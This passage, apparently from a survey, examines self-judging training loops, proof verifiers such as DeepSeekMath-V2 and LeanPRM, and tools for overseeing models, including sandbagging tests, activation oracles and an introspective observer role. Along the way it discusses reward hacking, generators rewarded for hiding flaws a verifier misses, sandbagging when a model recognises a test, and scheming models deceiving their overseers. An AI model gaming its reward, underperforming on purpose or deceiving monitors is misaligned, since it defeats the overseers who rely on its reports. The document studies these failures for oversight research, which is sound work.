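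Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding are still vulnerable to overoptimization, even though they use DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

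Retraining the reward model along the way should help under some conditions. Gao and colleagues considered dividing the distance *d* into *k* equal stages, with a new reward model trained on fresh human feedback at each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

*k* × (*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*).

The benefit over a single stage is therefore β*d* log *k*. The paper doesn't test this prediction, which assumes that each new reward model learns from the true standard. In a self-judging loop, the new judge learns from the previous judge, so the formula gives no reason to expect the same benefit.

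### How retraining can reinforce a blind spot

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *evaluator drift* for changes in the criteria by which a system judges its updates. A judge with fixed criteria can also distort the results if it is consistently biased. The survey warns that revising a judge on outputs it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots, but doesn't measure this risk.

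Suppose a judge compares medical answers and, in 20% of pairs, picks a confident answer over a more accurate but cautious one. A new judge trained on these verdicts can learn the same preference, just as the second bug-finder picked up the first one's blind spot. Meanwhile, the answering model learns to sound confident, so cautious answers become rare and the judge sees fewer pairs that could expose the mistake.

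Fresh comparisons with known answers can break this circle. If a doctor or the patient's later test results showed that the cautious answer was right, that label could correct the new judge's preference. For programs, running the code can provide such labels. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, trained a model against a frozen reward model and found that the reward model's score rose while the reward from running the model's code fell by 90%. When they repeated the training but kept updating the reward model with execution results for 10% of the outputs, the reward from running the code ended up six times as high as with the frozen reward model. Updating it with the same number of labels from an AI judge worked less well, which suggests that the source of the labels mattered as well as the retraining.

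The experiments were small, and the results varied with the task. In one set of very simple programs, choosing the candidate that a learned verifier scored highest eventually made true quality collapse. In a richer set, quality levelled off instead. Labels for the outputs the verifier currently scored highest were about ten times as efficient as labels for random ones. An overseer that can check only some answers should therefore check many of those its judge scores highest. An automatic alarm for drift would help the overseer decide when to check, but the one specified in advance failed its first test.

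### Whether self-judging keeps working

Later research doesn't show steady improvement on every kind of task. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and proposes having the model judge each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) argues theoretically that repeated rounds can become stable and overcome a poor starting model. But the reward it analyses is the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer, with no written verdict. Training on this reward makes likely answers more likely, which helps only if those answers tend to be right.

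A self-judge can fail even without drifting. In *RLVP* (2026), a model acted as its own critic, checking its attempts for rule violations. It caught every violation, but its false-positive rate was about 6%. When all attempts at a task failed, its verdicts were useless as a training reward, while a fixed rule worked in every run. A frozen copy of the critic, which couldn't drift, failed in the same way, so the researchers blame the false positives. The critic was still useful for finding violations outside training.

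A frozen judge can also stay accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that researchers adjusted once, on answers from four other models, so that its confidence matched how often it was right. They then used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model and checked all 25,600 answers in each run against the truth. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The reward didn't drift from the truth during training. Singh and colleagues saw worse results when their judges graded answers from newer models. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to exploit the calibrated judge's errors.

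### Tying the judge to tasks with known answers

Some newer systems let a model judge itself but regularly test it on *outcome-gradable tasks*, whose results software can score against a known standard. A prominent example is Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. According to Kimi's announcement, the model acts as its own critic on work such as research reports, where no program can check the result. In *Kimi K2*, a summary of the technical report, Nain writes that the developers first fine-tune the critic on existing preference data. The critic then compares pairs of the model's answers using *rubrics*, lists of criteria, some of them written by people. During reinforcement learning, the developers keep updating the critic with results from outcome-gradable tasks.

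This gives the critic a source of correction that Self-Rewarding lacks, but the correction comes from one kind of task and has to carry over to another. A critic that learns which programs pass their tests may still rate a polished research report above a more accurate one.

The connection is closer when the external check tests the same work that the critic judges. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) describes a critic that reads the code for a web page and decides which of the user's requirements the page meets. The critic never sees the page run, but training software compares its decisions with how the page behaves in a browser. The training follows the same two stages as in Xi and colleagues' work. DeepSeekMath-V2 applies a related idea to mathematics, using its proof verifier to label data for the verifier's successor.

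Self-written rubrics need a similar check, because a model that sets its own criteria can choose trivial ones and satisfy them all. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) therefore rewards answers for meeting both the model's own rubric and a "golden" rubric from an existing dataset. The golden rubric reduces the reward a model can gain by setting easy criteria, but only to the extent that it covers what a good answer needs.

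For many open-ended tasks, even the reference standard is another model. When Xi and colleagues extended their critic training to summaries, they replaced the answer key with a reward model's scores. Revising the summaries with the critic's help raised the average score from 19.69 to 20.81. Because a reward model also produced these scores, the gain doesn't establish that people would prefer the revised summaries.

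## A proof verifier that labels data for its successor: DeepSeekMath-V2

Software can check a model's numerical answer against an answer key, but a written proof has no such key. Checking only the number can miss faulty reasoning, and many theorems don't involve a number. Mathematicians still usually agree on whether a proof works, which makes proofs easier to judge than essays or research reports. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) relied on this agreement to start a training loop at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Experts scored proofs to train the first verifier. By the last two rounds, repeated checks by the verifier supplied all the new labels for its successor.

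### Training the first verifier

The team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An existing DeepSeek model wrote the proofs and revised them several times, because its first attempts were short and full of mistakes. Mathematicians then scored a random sample:

- 1 for a complete proof that justifies every step
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or leaves out details
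- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws it finds, and gives a score *s*′. If the experts' score is *s*, the verifier's reward is

R_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

Giving 0.5 to a proof whose correct score is 0 therefore earns half the reward, and giving it 1 earns nothing. A second factor, R_format, is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

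This reward depends only on the score. Suppose line 4 of a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, and the experts give the proof 0. A verifier that also gives it 0, but reports a nonexistent arithmetic mistake in line 9, receives the full reward. Anyone who uses its analysis to repair the proof will work on the wrong line.

Models often judge a proof correctly but explain their verdict poorly. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on 888 expert-annotated proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its score on those proofs fell to 55.1% when its explanation also had to match the experts' analysis.

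### Checking the criticism

Shao and colleagues' remedy was a *meta-verifier*, a model that checks whether the flaws in an analysis are real and whether they justify the score. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those ratings. Its rating then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

R_format · R_score · R_meta

Because the factors multiply, the verifier that reported a nonexistent mistake in line 9 now gets no reward, even though its score was right. The team trained the improved verifier on both sets of expert ratings so that one model could do both jobs.

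On proofs kept out of training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But training had rewarded the verifier for high ratings from the meta-verifier, so part of the rise could be over-optimisation, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with proxy reward models. Expert ratings of the new analyses would show how much.

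Kong and colleagues provide some separate evidence that rewarding explanations helps. They trained one verifier only on whether its verdict was right, and another on the quality of its explanation as well. The first rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs and the second 72.1%. Experts supplied the correct verdicts for the test, which covered only 94 proofs.

The DeepSeek meta-verifier is instructed to accept any analysis that reports no flaws, even if the proof contains obvious errors, so it can catch invented flaws but not missed ones. This does little harm while experts score the proofs, because a verifier that gives 1 to a proof worth 0 gets an R_score of zero. Without the experts' score, nothing in the formula penalises missed flaws. Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier can penalise them because it compares each analysis with one written by an expert, but that requires an expert to annotate every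 proof.

### Training the model that writes proofs

The verifier's score also serves as the reward for the subject model, a proof generator. Early on, when the team asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment too. If the verifier gives the proof *s* and the generator gives itself *s*′, the reward is

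R_format · (0.76 · *s* + 0.24 · R_score · R_meta),

where R_meta now rates the generator's analysis of its own proof. A generator that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains what is wrong with it earns 0.24. If it calls the same proof perfect, it earns nothing. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The generator does best by finding and fixing as many flaws as it can before it answers.

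However, *s* is the verifier's score, which can be wrong. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw in a proof and sets *s* to 1, a generator that reports the flaw and gives itself 0 earns 0.76, while one that claims the proof is perfect earns 1. The formula therefore rewards the generator for not reporting flaws that the verifier misses. Shao and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

### How the verifier labels new proofs

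As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler and expert scoring becomes slower. The team first sped up the experts' work by showing them several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. Reviewing these analyses was the job that the meta-verifier had already learned, and it was easier than finding flaws from scratch. The team then automated the whole procedure:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
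2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the system runs *m* meta-checks. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, the proof receives that score as its label.
4. If no reported flaw survives the meta-checks, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

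For example, suppose *n* = 8, *m* = 3 and *k* = 2. Five analyses find no issues, one gives the proof 0.5 and two give it 0. If the meta-checks confirm both zero scores, the label is 0. If they confirm only one, the proof goes to an expert or is dropped from the data set.

This procedure completely replaced human annotation in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues report that its labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks, but give no rate of agreement.

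The new verifier inherits weights as well as labels from its predecessor, so a blind spot can reach it through either. In each round, the team trains the verifier first and then trains the generator from a copy of it. They combine the skills of both in one model by *rejection fine-tuning*, which means training on sampled outputs after discarding the poor ones. The next round's verifier starts from that model. Wang and colleagues' Self-Taught Evaluators instead started each round from the original model.

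### What repeated checks can miss

Running many analyses works well if each has an independent chance of finding a flaw. For example, suppose *k* is 1, each analysis catches a real flaw with probability 0.3, and the meta-checks always confirm real flaws. If the analyses are independent, the chance that all eight miss the flaw is 0.7⁸, or 5.8%.

Now suppose that 10% of flaws are invisible to every copy of the verifier, while each analysis still catches any other flaw with probability 0.3. Eight analyses then miss

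0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7⁸ = 15.2%

of flaws. Further analyses can't bring this below 10%.

| Number of analyses | Flaws missed if none are invisible | Flaws missed if 10% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 73% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 10.3% |
| 64 | less than 0.1% | 10.0% |

A bad proof whose flaw is missed enters the next training set with the label 1. With eight analyses, about two-thirds of these mislabeled proofs contain an invisible flaw, and with 16, about 97% do. The extra analyses make the labels more accurate overall, but nearly all the remaining errors are of the same kind, and a successor can learn a consistent error much more easily than a random one.

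Raising *k* doesn't help with this, because a proof with no confirmed flaw reports would still get the label 1. It does guard against false alarms. If *k* were 2, a proof with one confirmed report would go to an expert or be left out.

As with the two bug-finders, testing one analysis alone wouldn't reveal the problem. A developer who measured the average catch rate of 27% in the second scenario and assumed independence would expect eight analyses to miss 8.1%, about half the true rate.

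Kong and colleagues' results show that repeated checks can be far from independent. Their trained verifier rejected 77.0% of invalid proofs in one pass. They then accepted a proof only if eight passes all accepted it. If the errors had been independent, fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000 would have passed, but 15.0% did.

Valid proofs show the same pattern. A single pass accepted 81.4% of them. If the passes had been independent, all eight would have accepted only about 19%, but all eight accepted 79.4%. Evidently the passes mostly gave the same verdict on a given proof, whether or not that verdict was right.

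These figures come from the same 94 proofs and a different verifier, so they don't measure the size of DeepSeek's blind spot. Kong and colleagues also chose proofs partly because repeated checks by an untrained version of the verifier disagreed about them. That should have made disagreement more common, so this selection probably doesn't explain the result.

### Competition results

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues combined the generator with a large search. The system starts with 64 proofs of a problem and checks each one 64 times, producing 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It keeps the 64 highest-scoring proofs, revises them in response to the analyses, and repeats this until one proof passes all 64 checks, up to 16 times. Human experts then graded the best proof.

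| Test | Result | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a US undergraduate contest | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, basic and advanced halves | 99.0% and 61.9% | Experts |
| 91 in-house problems at the level of a Chinese school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | The system's own verifier |
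| Shortlist for the 2024 International Olympiad | Scores rose as the generator made more revisions | The system's own verifier |

Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 65.7% on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, slightly ahead of DeepSeekMath-V2. The IMO-ProofBench percentages come from The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*.

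The contest results are good evidence that the verifier is useful. On the 20 problems that experts considered fully solved, the winning proofs had passed all 64 checks. On the other four, DeepSeekMath-V2 reports that the generator "typically" identified the real issues in its proofs, so we don't know whether a flawed proof ever passed every check. Twenty-four problems are too few to estimate how often that would happen in a large training set.

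The results that the verifier graded are harder to interpret. DeepSeek's generator had been trained to get high scores from this verifier and the competing models hadn't, so it may have learned what the verifier rewards or misses. The improvement on the shortlist problems has the same weakness, since the generator revised its proofs using a standard it had learned from the verifier.

### Why proofs suit this method

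Proofs are a favourable case because a critic can usually point to a particular step, and a meta-verifier can check whether it follows from the earlier steps without solving the problem. A research report on a model's safety, however, may be flawed because it addresses the wrong question or omits an important experiment, even if no single sentence in it is faulty.

Even in mathematics, though, people have to decide how much a proof may leave out. Kong and colleagues examined the 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious error. A verifier that labels its successor's data passes on its standard for acceptable omissions along with its ability to find mistakes.

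Mathematics also has an external check that most fields lack. A *proof assistant* such as Lean is software that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. It doesn't rely on a trained model, but translating an ordinary proof into a formal language is difficult. DeepSeekMath-V2 writes and judges its proofs in ordinary language, so its training doesn't use this check.

### Using Lean to label ordinary proofs

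Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, used Lean to help train a verifier for proofs in ordinary language. They asked a model, in most cases Claude Sonnet 5, to prove a theorem in numbered steps and to write each step in both prose and Lean. They didn't show the model Lean's response, because they wanted examples of genuine mistakes and the model could have used the response to correct them.

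Lean then checked the formal steps. If all passed and a second model confirmed that the prose matched, every step was labelled "correct". Otherwise, the steps before the first failure were labelled correct, and the failed step and everything after it incorrect. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without human annotation.

The verifier trains only on the prose. Part of its reward depends on the share of correct steps it recognises multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it recognises. When a proof contains both kinds, the verifier can't earn that part by giving every step the same label.

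After this training, a small 4-billion-parameter model labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, up from 48.2%. The same model reached 60.3% after equal training on PRM800K, an older set of about 800,000 human step labels. The test proofs came from the same source as the Lean-labelled training data, which favours the new method, but the Lean-trained verifier also did better on three of four outside benchmarks.

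Its practical advantage was smaller. When choosing among 16 attempts at an olympiad-level problem, it picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from an AI judge, so some of the improvement may come from training on full proofs instead of short solutions, not from Lean's labels.

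Lean's verdicts also needed interpretation, because a formal step can fail on a technicality even when the mathematics is sound. The second model therefore had to identify which failures came from mathematical errors. The researchers used another model, Claude Opus 5, to review a sample of proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The team then removed the categories of failure that were mostly technical. In each of the two largest remaining categories, the reviewer still classified 13 of 30 rejected steps as sound.

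These weaknesses are nearly the reverse of those in DeepSeek's procedure. A "correct" label from Lean is fairly reliable, because the whole formal proof passed, while an "incorrect" one may reflect a clumsy translation. DeepSeek's system gives a low score only when several checks confirm a specific flaw, but gives 1 whenever they find nothing. Adding proofs that Lean has rejected could therefore supply examples of flaws that every copy of DeepSeek's verifier misses. Such flaws probably exist, since four leading general-purpose models all mislabelled the same 26 of LeanPRM's 200 test proofs, though some of those cases depend on labelling conventions.

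LeanPRM doesn't form a loop, because its verifier doesn't label data for another verifier. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using such verifiers as reward models for training better provers. Stronger provers would write harder proofs for Lean to label, so this could become a loop, though the labels would still come mainly from Lean.

### Later DeepSeek models

DeepSeek soon moved the method into its general-purpose models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained a variant called Speciale with DeepSeekMath-V2's data and reward method. Speciale scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 102 of 126 at that year's China Mathematical Olympiad. For each problem, it revised its proof until it gave the proof a perfect score or reached a limit on revisions.

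*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a broader use of self-judging, similar to Kimi K2's. For tasks that rules or test cases can't easily score, the model being trained also acts as the reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. The developers supply rubrics and a small set of human annotations.

In mathematics, DeepSeek-V4 uses its learned verifier more cautiously. The model writes solutions in ordinary language and filters them by self-verification, as in DeepSeekMath-V2. An agent then uses the surviving solutions to guide a proof in Lean, which counts only if a strict formal checker accepts it. If self-verification passes a flawed solution, the agent wastes time on it, but the checker still rejects any invalid proof. The system scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam problems with this procedure.

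*Eureka* (2026), a service that produces Lean proofs for researchers, uses a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash, in a similar role without fine-tuning it. For proofs in ordinary language, the learned verifier still makes the final judgment, and it can be wrong. In Kong and colleagues' test of 11 general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall score when the scoring included explanations, yet it accepted 29.4% of the invalid proofs.

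## Models trained to answer questions about another model

DeepSeek's verifier judges a model's work one proof at a time. An overseer may also have questions about the model itself, such as whether it does worse on purpose when it recognises a test. Running experiments on the model can often settle this, whereas reading a single reply rarely does. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* (July 2026) proposes training a helper on the results of about a billion such experiments. Results so far cover only the early steps of this plan.

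### The case for specialised assistants

Transluce proposes to train assistants specifically for oversight, which requires enough data. In his post on oversight assistants, co-founder Jacob Steinhardt points out that AI has improved fastest where data is plentiful, as in programming and mathematics. A subject model can supply oversight data in almost any quantity, including its replies and its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

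Steinhardt's main evidence is a model that describes what makes individual neurons in a neural network respond. Transluce fine-tuned it from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and it outperformed GPT-4, which is probably about ten times as large. A commenter asked whether the model had just learned to get high scores from an AI judge. Steinhardt replied that the score compares predicted neuron activity with real activity. But another language model makes those predictions from the descriptions, and he thought the small model was probably exploiting this to some extent. When he spot-checked descriptions by hand, the higher-scoring ones still seemed better.

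If small specialised helpers can answer questions about another model well, outside groups could oversee the strongest models without building one. They would also avoid the conflict of interest a company has when it tests its own product.

Another commenter raised the possibility of *scheming*, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers. Steinhardt hoped that a sufficiently powerful overseer would catch a scheming subject model. He argued that the overseer itself can be much smaller than the leading models and is therefore less likely to develop strange traits. This argument weakens as the helper models grow. In a September 2026 talk, *Oversight Foundation Models*, Steinhardt reported training helpers with up to 1.1 trillion parameters.

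The commenter had been thinking of the subject model. As it becomes more capable, it could learn to deceive even an overseer that grades outputs better than any person. Using the overseer only for occasional audits would give the subject model fewer chances to learn to deceive it, but would also make the overseer less useful.

### Writing a question as a program

Transluce treats the subject model as a small world to experiment on. A Python program can change this world, for instance by editing the prompt, altering the activations or fine-tuning the model. It can then measure the effect. One of the plan's examples looks for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test:

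1. The program starts with a description of a type of task, such as moderately difficult coding problems that might appear in a benchmark.
2. It sets up a judge, the model Qwen3-32B, to rate the technical skill of a reply from 0 to 10.
3. Claude Opus 4.8 writes 20 tasks that fit the description.
4. The subject model answers each task with the words "SAFETY EVAL" at the top of the prompt.
5. The subject model answers the same tasks without those words.
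6. The program takes the judge's average rating for the unlabelled tasks and subtracts the average for the labelled ones.
7. It prints whether the difference is greater than 1.5.
8. It prints the description from step 1.

The order of the last two steps matters. The helper learns as any language model does, by predicting what comes next in a text. Here the text contains the program, then the word "True", then the description of the tasks. To predict the description, the helper has to work out which types of task make the subject model sandbag. The program runs from cause to effect, and the helper learns to reason from effect back to cause:

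P(task type | gap) ∝ P(task type) × P(gap | task type).

Transluce's *oversight-as-inference hypothesis* is that every well-defined oversight question can take this form. The programs may call the subject model, the helper itself, and human or AI judges. Transluce supports the hypothesis with worked examples. To look for a hidden objective, for instance, the helper proposes goals that the subject model's replies advance and that the model denies having when asked, both more than 60% of the time. A separate judge checks each condition.

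The term "well-defined" excludes the kind of question that most worried Bowkis and colleagues, such as what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety, because nobody knows how to write such a question as a program.

In the finished system, a person would ask a question in ordinary language, and the helper would write the program and propose inputs. The person could run the code to check them. Positive findings would therefore be easy to check, but negative ones would not, as with the security holes that Leike and colleagues discussed.

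### The planned training

Transluce estimates that at least 10,000 papers on the science of machine learning are available, with about ten usable experiments in each. An AI assistant would turn these experiments into roughly 100,000 programs. Running each program on about 10,000 inputs would produce a billion records, or about a trillion *tokens* (words or parts of words). That is enough text to train a model with tens of billions of parameters from scratch.

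Transluce would start much smaller and continue only if each stage worked:

| Stage | Training | Planned size | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few tasks, each separately | About 10,000 records; 1–8 billion parameters | Predictions improve steadily, and the helper begins to manage tasks of medium difficulty |
| 2 | About 100 tasks together | About 100,000 records; 8–30 billion parameters | Learning many tasks improves performance on each one |
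| 3 | A broad mixture | 1–10 million records; 30–100 billion parameters | The helper does well without training on the specific task, and eventually beats stage 1 |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning on finding prompts that cause a given behaviour | Not fixed | The helper comes close to an evolutionary search that uses the same computation |
| 5 | Reinforcement learning on many kinds of task | Not fixed | Broad training beats separate training for each kind |

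Even the largest run in stage 3 would use only 1% of the planned billion records.

The last two stages address rare behaviours. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, described a prompt, found by one of Transluce's trained investigator agents, that led a Qwen model to advise a depressed user to injure themselves. Most attempts to find such a prompt fail and earn no reward, so the agent has little to learn from. The plan therefore has the helper submit a whole distribution *Q* of prompts *x* and responses *y*, and rewards it with the average of

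log P₀(*x*) + log P_S(*y* | *x*) − log *Q*(*x*, *y*) + λ · Judge(*x*, *y*).

The first term rewards natural prompts, the second rewards responses that the subject model is likely to give, and the third rewards variety. The last term is the judge's verdict multiplied by a weight λ. A helper therefore scores poorly if it finds only a bizarre prompt, or a response the subject model would almost never write, even if the judge approves.

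A model trained to answer questions about another model can still exploit the mistakes of the judge that scores its answers. Transluce describes a hypothetical training run in which a cheaper judge scores the practice attempts and a stronger one scores the final answer. This helps to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes.

After that, the helper would learn to handle questions in ordinary language. Another model would write most of the examples by describing existing programs as questions. People would also write questions and rate the helper's programs and answers.

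Besides the larger assistants, Steinhardt announced scaling laws for finding prompts that cause a given behaviour, which matches the task in stage 1. The plan's main assumption is that training on thousands of different programs produces a helper that can answer new kinds of question, and a single hard task doesn't test this.

### Programs that call the helper

Some programs in the plan use material that the helper writes. One tests whether a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, affects the answer. The subject model reasons and answers, then Claude suggests a different answer. The helper writes eight lines of reasoning that would lead to Claude's answer, and the subject model continues from each. If the subject model mostly returns to its original answer, the written reasoning probably has little influence.

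But the subject model may also return to its original answer because the helper's reasoning was unconvincing. The program calls for reasoning that a judge would accept as leading to the new answer, but doesn't run that judge on the helper's output. A weak helper could therefore make a model's reasoning look irrelevant when it isn't.

Transluce regards these calls as a strength because they let the helper build complex concepts out of simpler ones. Another example is a search for the pattern of activations that represents an idea such as "the user is a competent programmer". For each candidate pattern, the helper supplies 20 texts that should activate it strongly, and a judge decides whether the texts share the idea. The results of any later program that uses the resulting pattern also depend on how well the helper chose those texts.

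These programs produce results that depend on one version of the helper, and those results become training data for the next version. If the first version misses a kind of text, the concept it helps define will exclude that kind, and the next version will learn the narrower concept. Rerunning the old programs with the new helper would show which results have changed, but not which version is right.

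### Can the training data be wrong?

Transluce argues that the training data "can never be 'wrong'", because each answer comes from running the code. This is true in the sense that each answer records what the program did when it ran, even if the AI assistant misread the paper that inspired the program. DeepSeek's verifier had no such guarantee when it gave a flawed proof the label 1.

However, the overseer's question is about sandbagging, while the program reports a difference in ratings from the judge, Qwen3-32B. Suppose the judge gives higher ratings to longer answers, and the subject model writes shorter ones when the prompt contains "SAFETY EVAL". The program may then print "True" even though the answers are equally good. A helper trained on many such results learns to predict the judge's preferences along with the subject model's behaviour. The plan varies the judge in at least one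 task, so the helper could learn how judges differ, but it could not learn which mistakes they all make.

The program can also test the wrong thing. The sandbagging example uses a scale from 0 to 10, but the plan's notes define a judge's score as a number from 0 to 1. On the second scale, the difference could never exceed 1.5, so the program would print "False" for every model. This is a small error in a sketch, but similar errors in a collection of 100,000 automatically written programs would produce many records that accurately report the results of useless tests.

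The choice of training inputs also matters, because it determines P(task type) in the formula above. Suppose the subject model sandbags on 1% of coding task types and 20% of chemistry task types. If 10% of the training inputs are about chemistry and the rest are about coding, chemistry accounts for 69% of sandbagging cases. If only 1% are about chemistry, it accounts for 17%. A helper trained on the second set would mostly suggest coding tasks, even though the subject model's behavior is the same in both cases. Transluce acknowledges that an unnatural choice of inputs could lead to poor answers, and lists input sampling among its unsolved problems.

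### Helpers that read activations

An *activation oracle*, an existing helper of a similar kind, receives another model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that these helpers can reveal information a model was fine-tuned to hide, such as the secret word in a guessing game, and that they improve with larger and more varied training sets.

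Models trained to answer questions about another model may detect less than they seem to. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracles' successes to recovering the text near an activation and paraphrasing it. In three tests where recovering that text couldn't help, the oracles did no better than chance, or barely better. In one of these tests, the oracle had to tell whether a model had changed its answer to please the user, when the model's written reasoning never mentioned the user.

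An activation oracle usually starts as a copy of the subject model or a close relative, so it can inherit a blind spot. In August 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested this with small models they had trained to favour Italian food or bring up military submarines. An oracle built from an Italian-food model usually missed the same preference in other models, but detected the submarine fixation about as well as an oracle built from a normal model. An oracle built from a submarine model showed the reverse pattern.

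Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the oracle learns to ignore anything that is present in every training example but never part of the right answer. For an oracle built from the Italian-food model, this includes the preference for Italian food. They describe their experiment as a worst case, because the starting models showed the quirk fully. But an overseer may not have an earlier, clean copy of a model to start from, especially if the unwanted behaviour arose during the model's original training.

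### An observer inside the subject model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) builds the helper into the subject model. Chat models already distinguish user text from assistant text. The researchers added a third role, the *observer*, which answers questions about the assistant. The assistant doesn't receive the observer's answers, so they don't affect the rest of the conversation. Because both roles use the same weights, the observer has access to the computation behind the assistant's replies.

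Researchers trained an observer in Qwen3.6-27B in two stages. In the first, they fine-tuned it on 44,900 questions and answers and kept another 5,000 for testing. Half of the questions asked what the assistant would do next, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers after seeing five of the assistant's actual replies. The other half asked about a reply the assistant had already given. For these, the researchers had told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the reply without seeing that instruction.

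The second stage used reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason before answering. In one task, it predicted how often the assistant would show a behaviour after a specific change to the prompt. If the observer predicts a probability *p* and the target estimated from ten real replies is *y*, its reward is

1 − (*p* − *y*)².

Predicting 70% when the target is 20% therefore scores 0.75. In the other task, the observer picked out the assistant's likely behaviour from alternatives based on other models' replies.

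The researchers then tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour it hadn't trained on. In one test, the user gave an opinion and the assistant then judged whether somebody had behaved badly, for example by not tipping for a takeaway meal. The observer had to say whether the assistant would have judged differently without the user's opinion. In another, the observer had to say whether the assistant's numerical estimates would shift if a high estimate sent money to a bad cause.

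The figures below are *AUROCs* averaged over the five tests. An AUROC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Original assistant | Assistant after observer training |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 | 0.899 |
| A larger model, GLM-5.3, reading the transcript | 0.828 | 0.848 |
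| Transluce's activation oracle | 0.796 | 0.849 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 | 0.892 |

Two larger models trained on the same questions scored only 0.684 and 0.647, so the observer's advantage doesn't come from the data alone. With similar training and no separate observer, the assistant itself scored 0.877. When trained for general honesty instead, it scored 0.864, or 0.884 with a special prompt.

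The second stage helped less than one might expect. It raised the observer's score from 0.719 to 0.823 when the observer reasoned first, but the best result, 0.907, came from immediate answers. The researchers think the answer format mostly explains this gap, because a probability the observer states is coarser than the probabilities it assigns internally to "yes" and "no". The tests cover only one model, and the reward-hacking test has just 40 cases.

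The activation oracle predicted what the assistant would do next better than the observer did, answering 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly compared with 63%. Transluce trained it on a few fixed tasks, so neither result is strong evidence about a helper trained on thousands of programs.

After observer training, simply asking the assistant worked almost as well as asking the observer, an unexpected improvement (last column). The assistant may have picked up the observer's ability to describe its behaviour, or its misbehaviour may have become easier to spot. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

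### When the subject model changes

A helper that has learned facts about one model can become out of date when that model changes. This can happen to an observer during its own training, which also changes the assistant. The training answers describe the original Qwen, so the observer could learn to describe the assistant as it was before training.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses *on-policy distillation* to limit the loss of general ability during observer training. Between steps of observer training, the assistant answers ordinary prompts, and the researchers train it to match the word-by-word probabilities that the original Qwen assigns to those answers. This largely preserved the assistant's scores on standard benchmarks.

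The assistant still changed, and its typical reply to one set of training prompts shrank from 178 words to 140. When the researchers generated new replies to 120 training prompts, only 70% of the answers about future behaviour and 34% of those about hidden traits still fitted them. The second figure probably exaggerates the change, because each hidden-trait answer described one particular reply and might not have fitted a second reply from the original Qwen either. At least 15% of the hidden-trait answers even quoted a different reply from the one they were supposed to describe.

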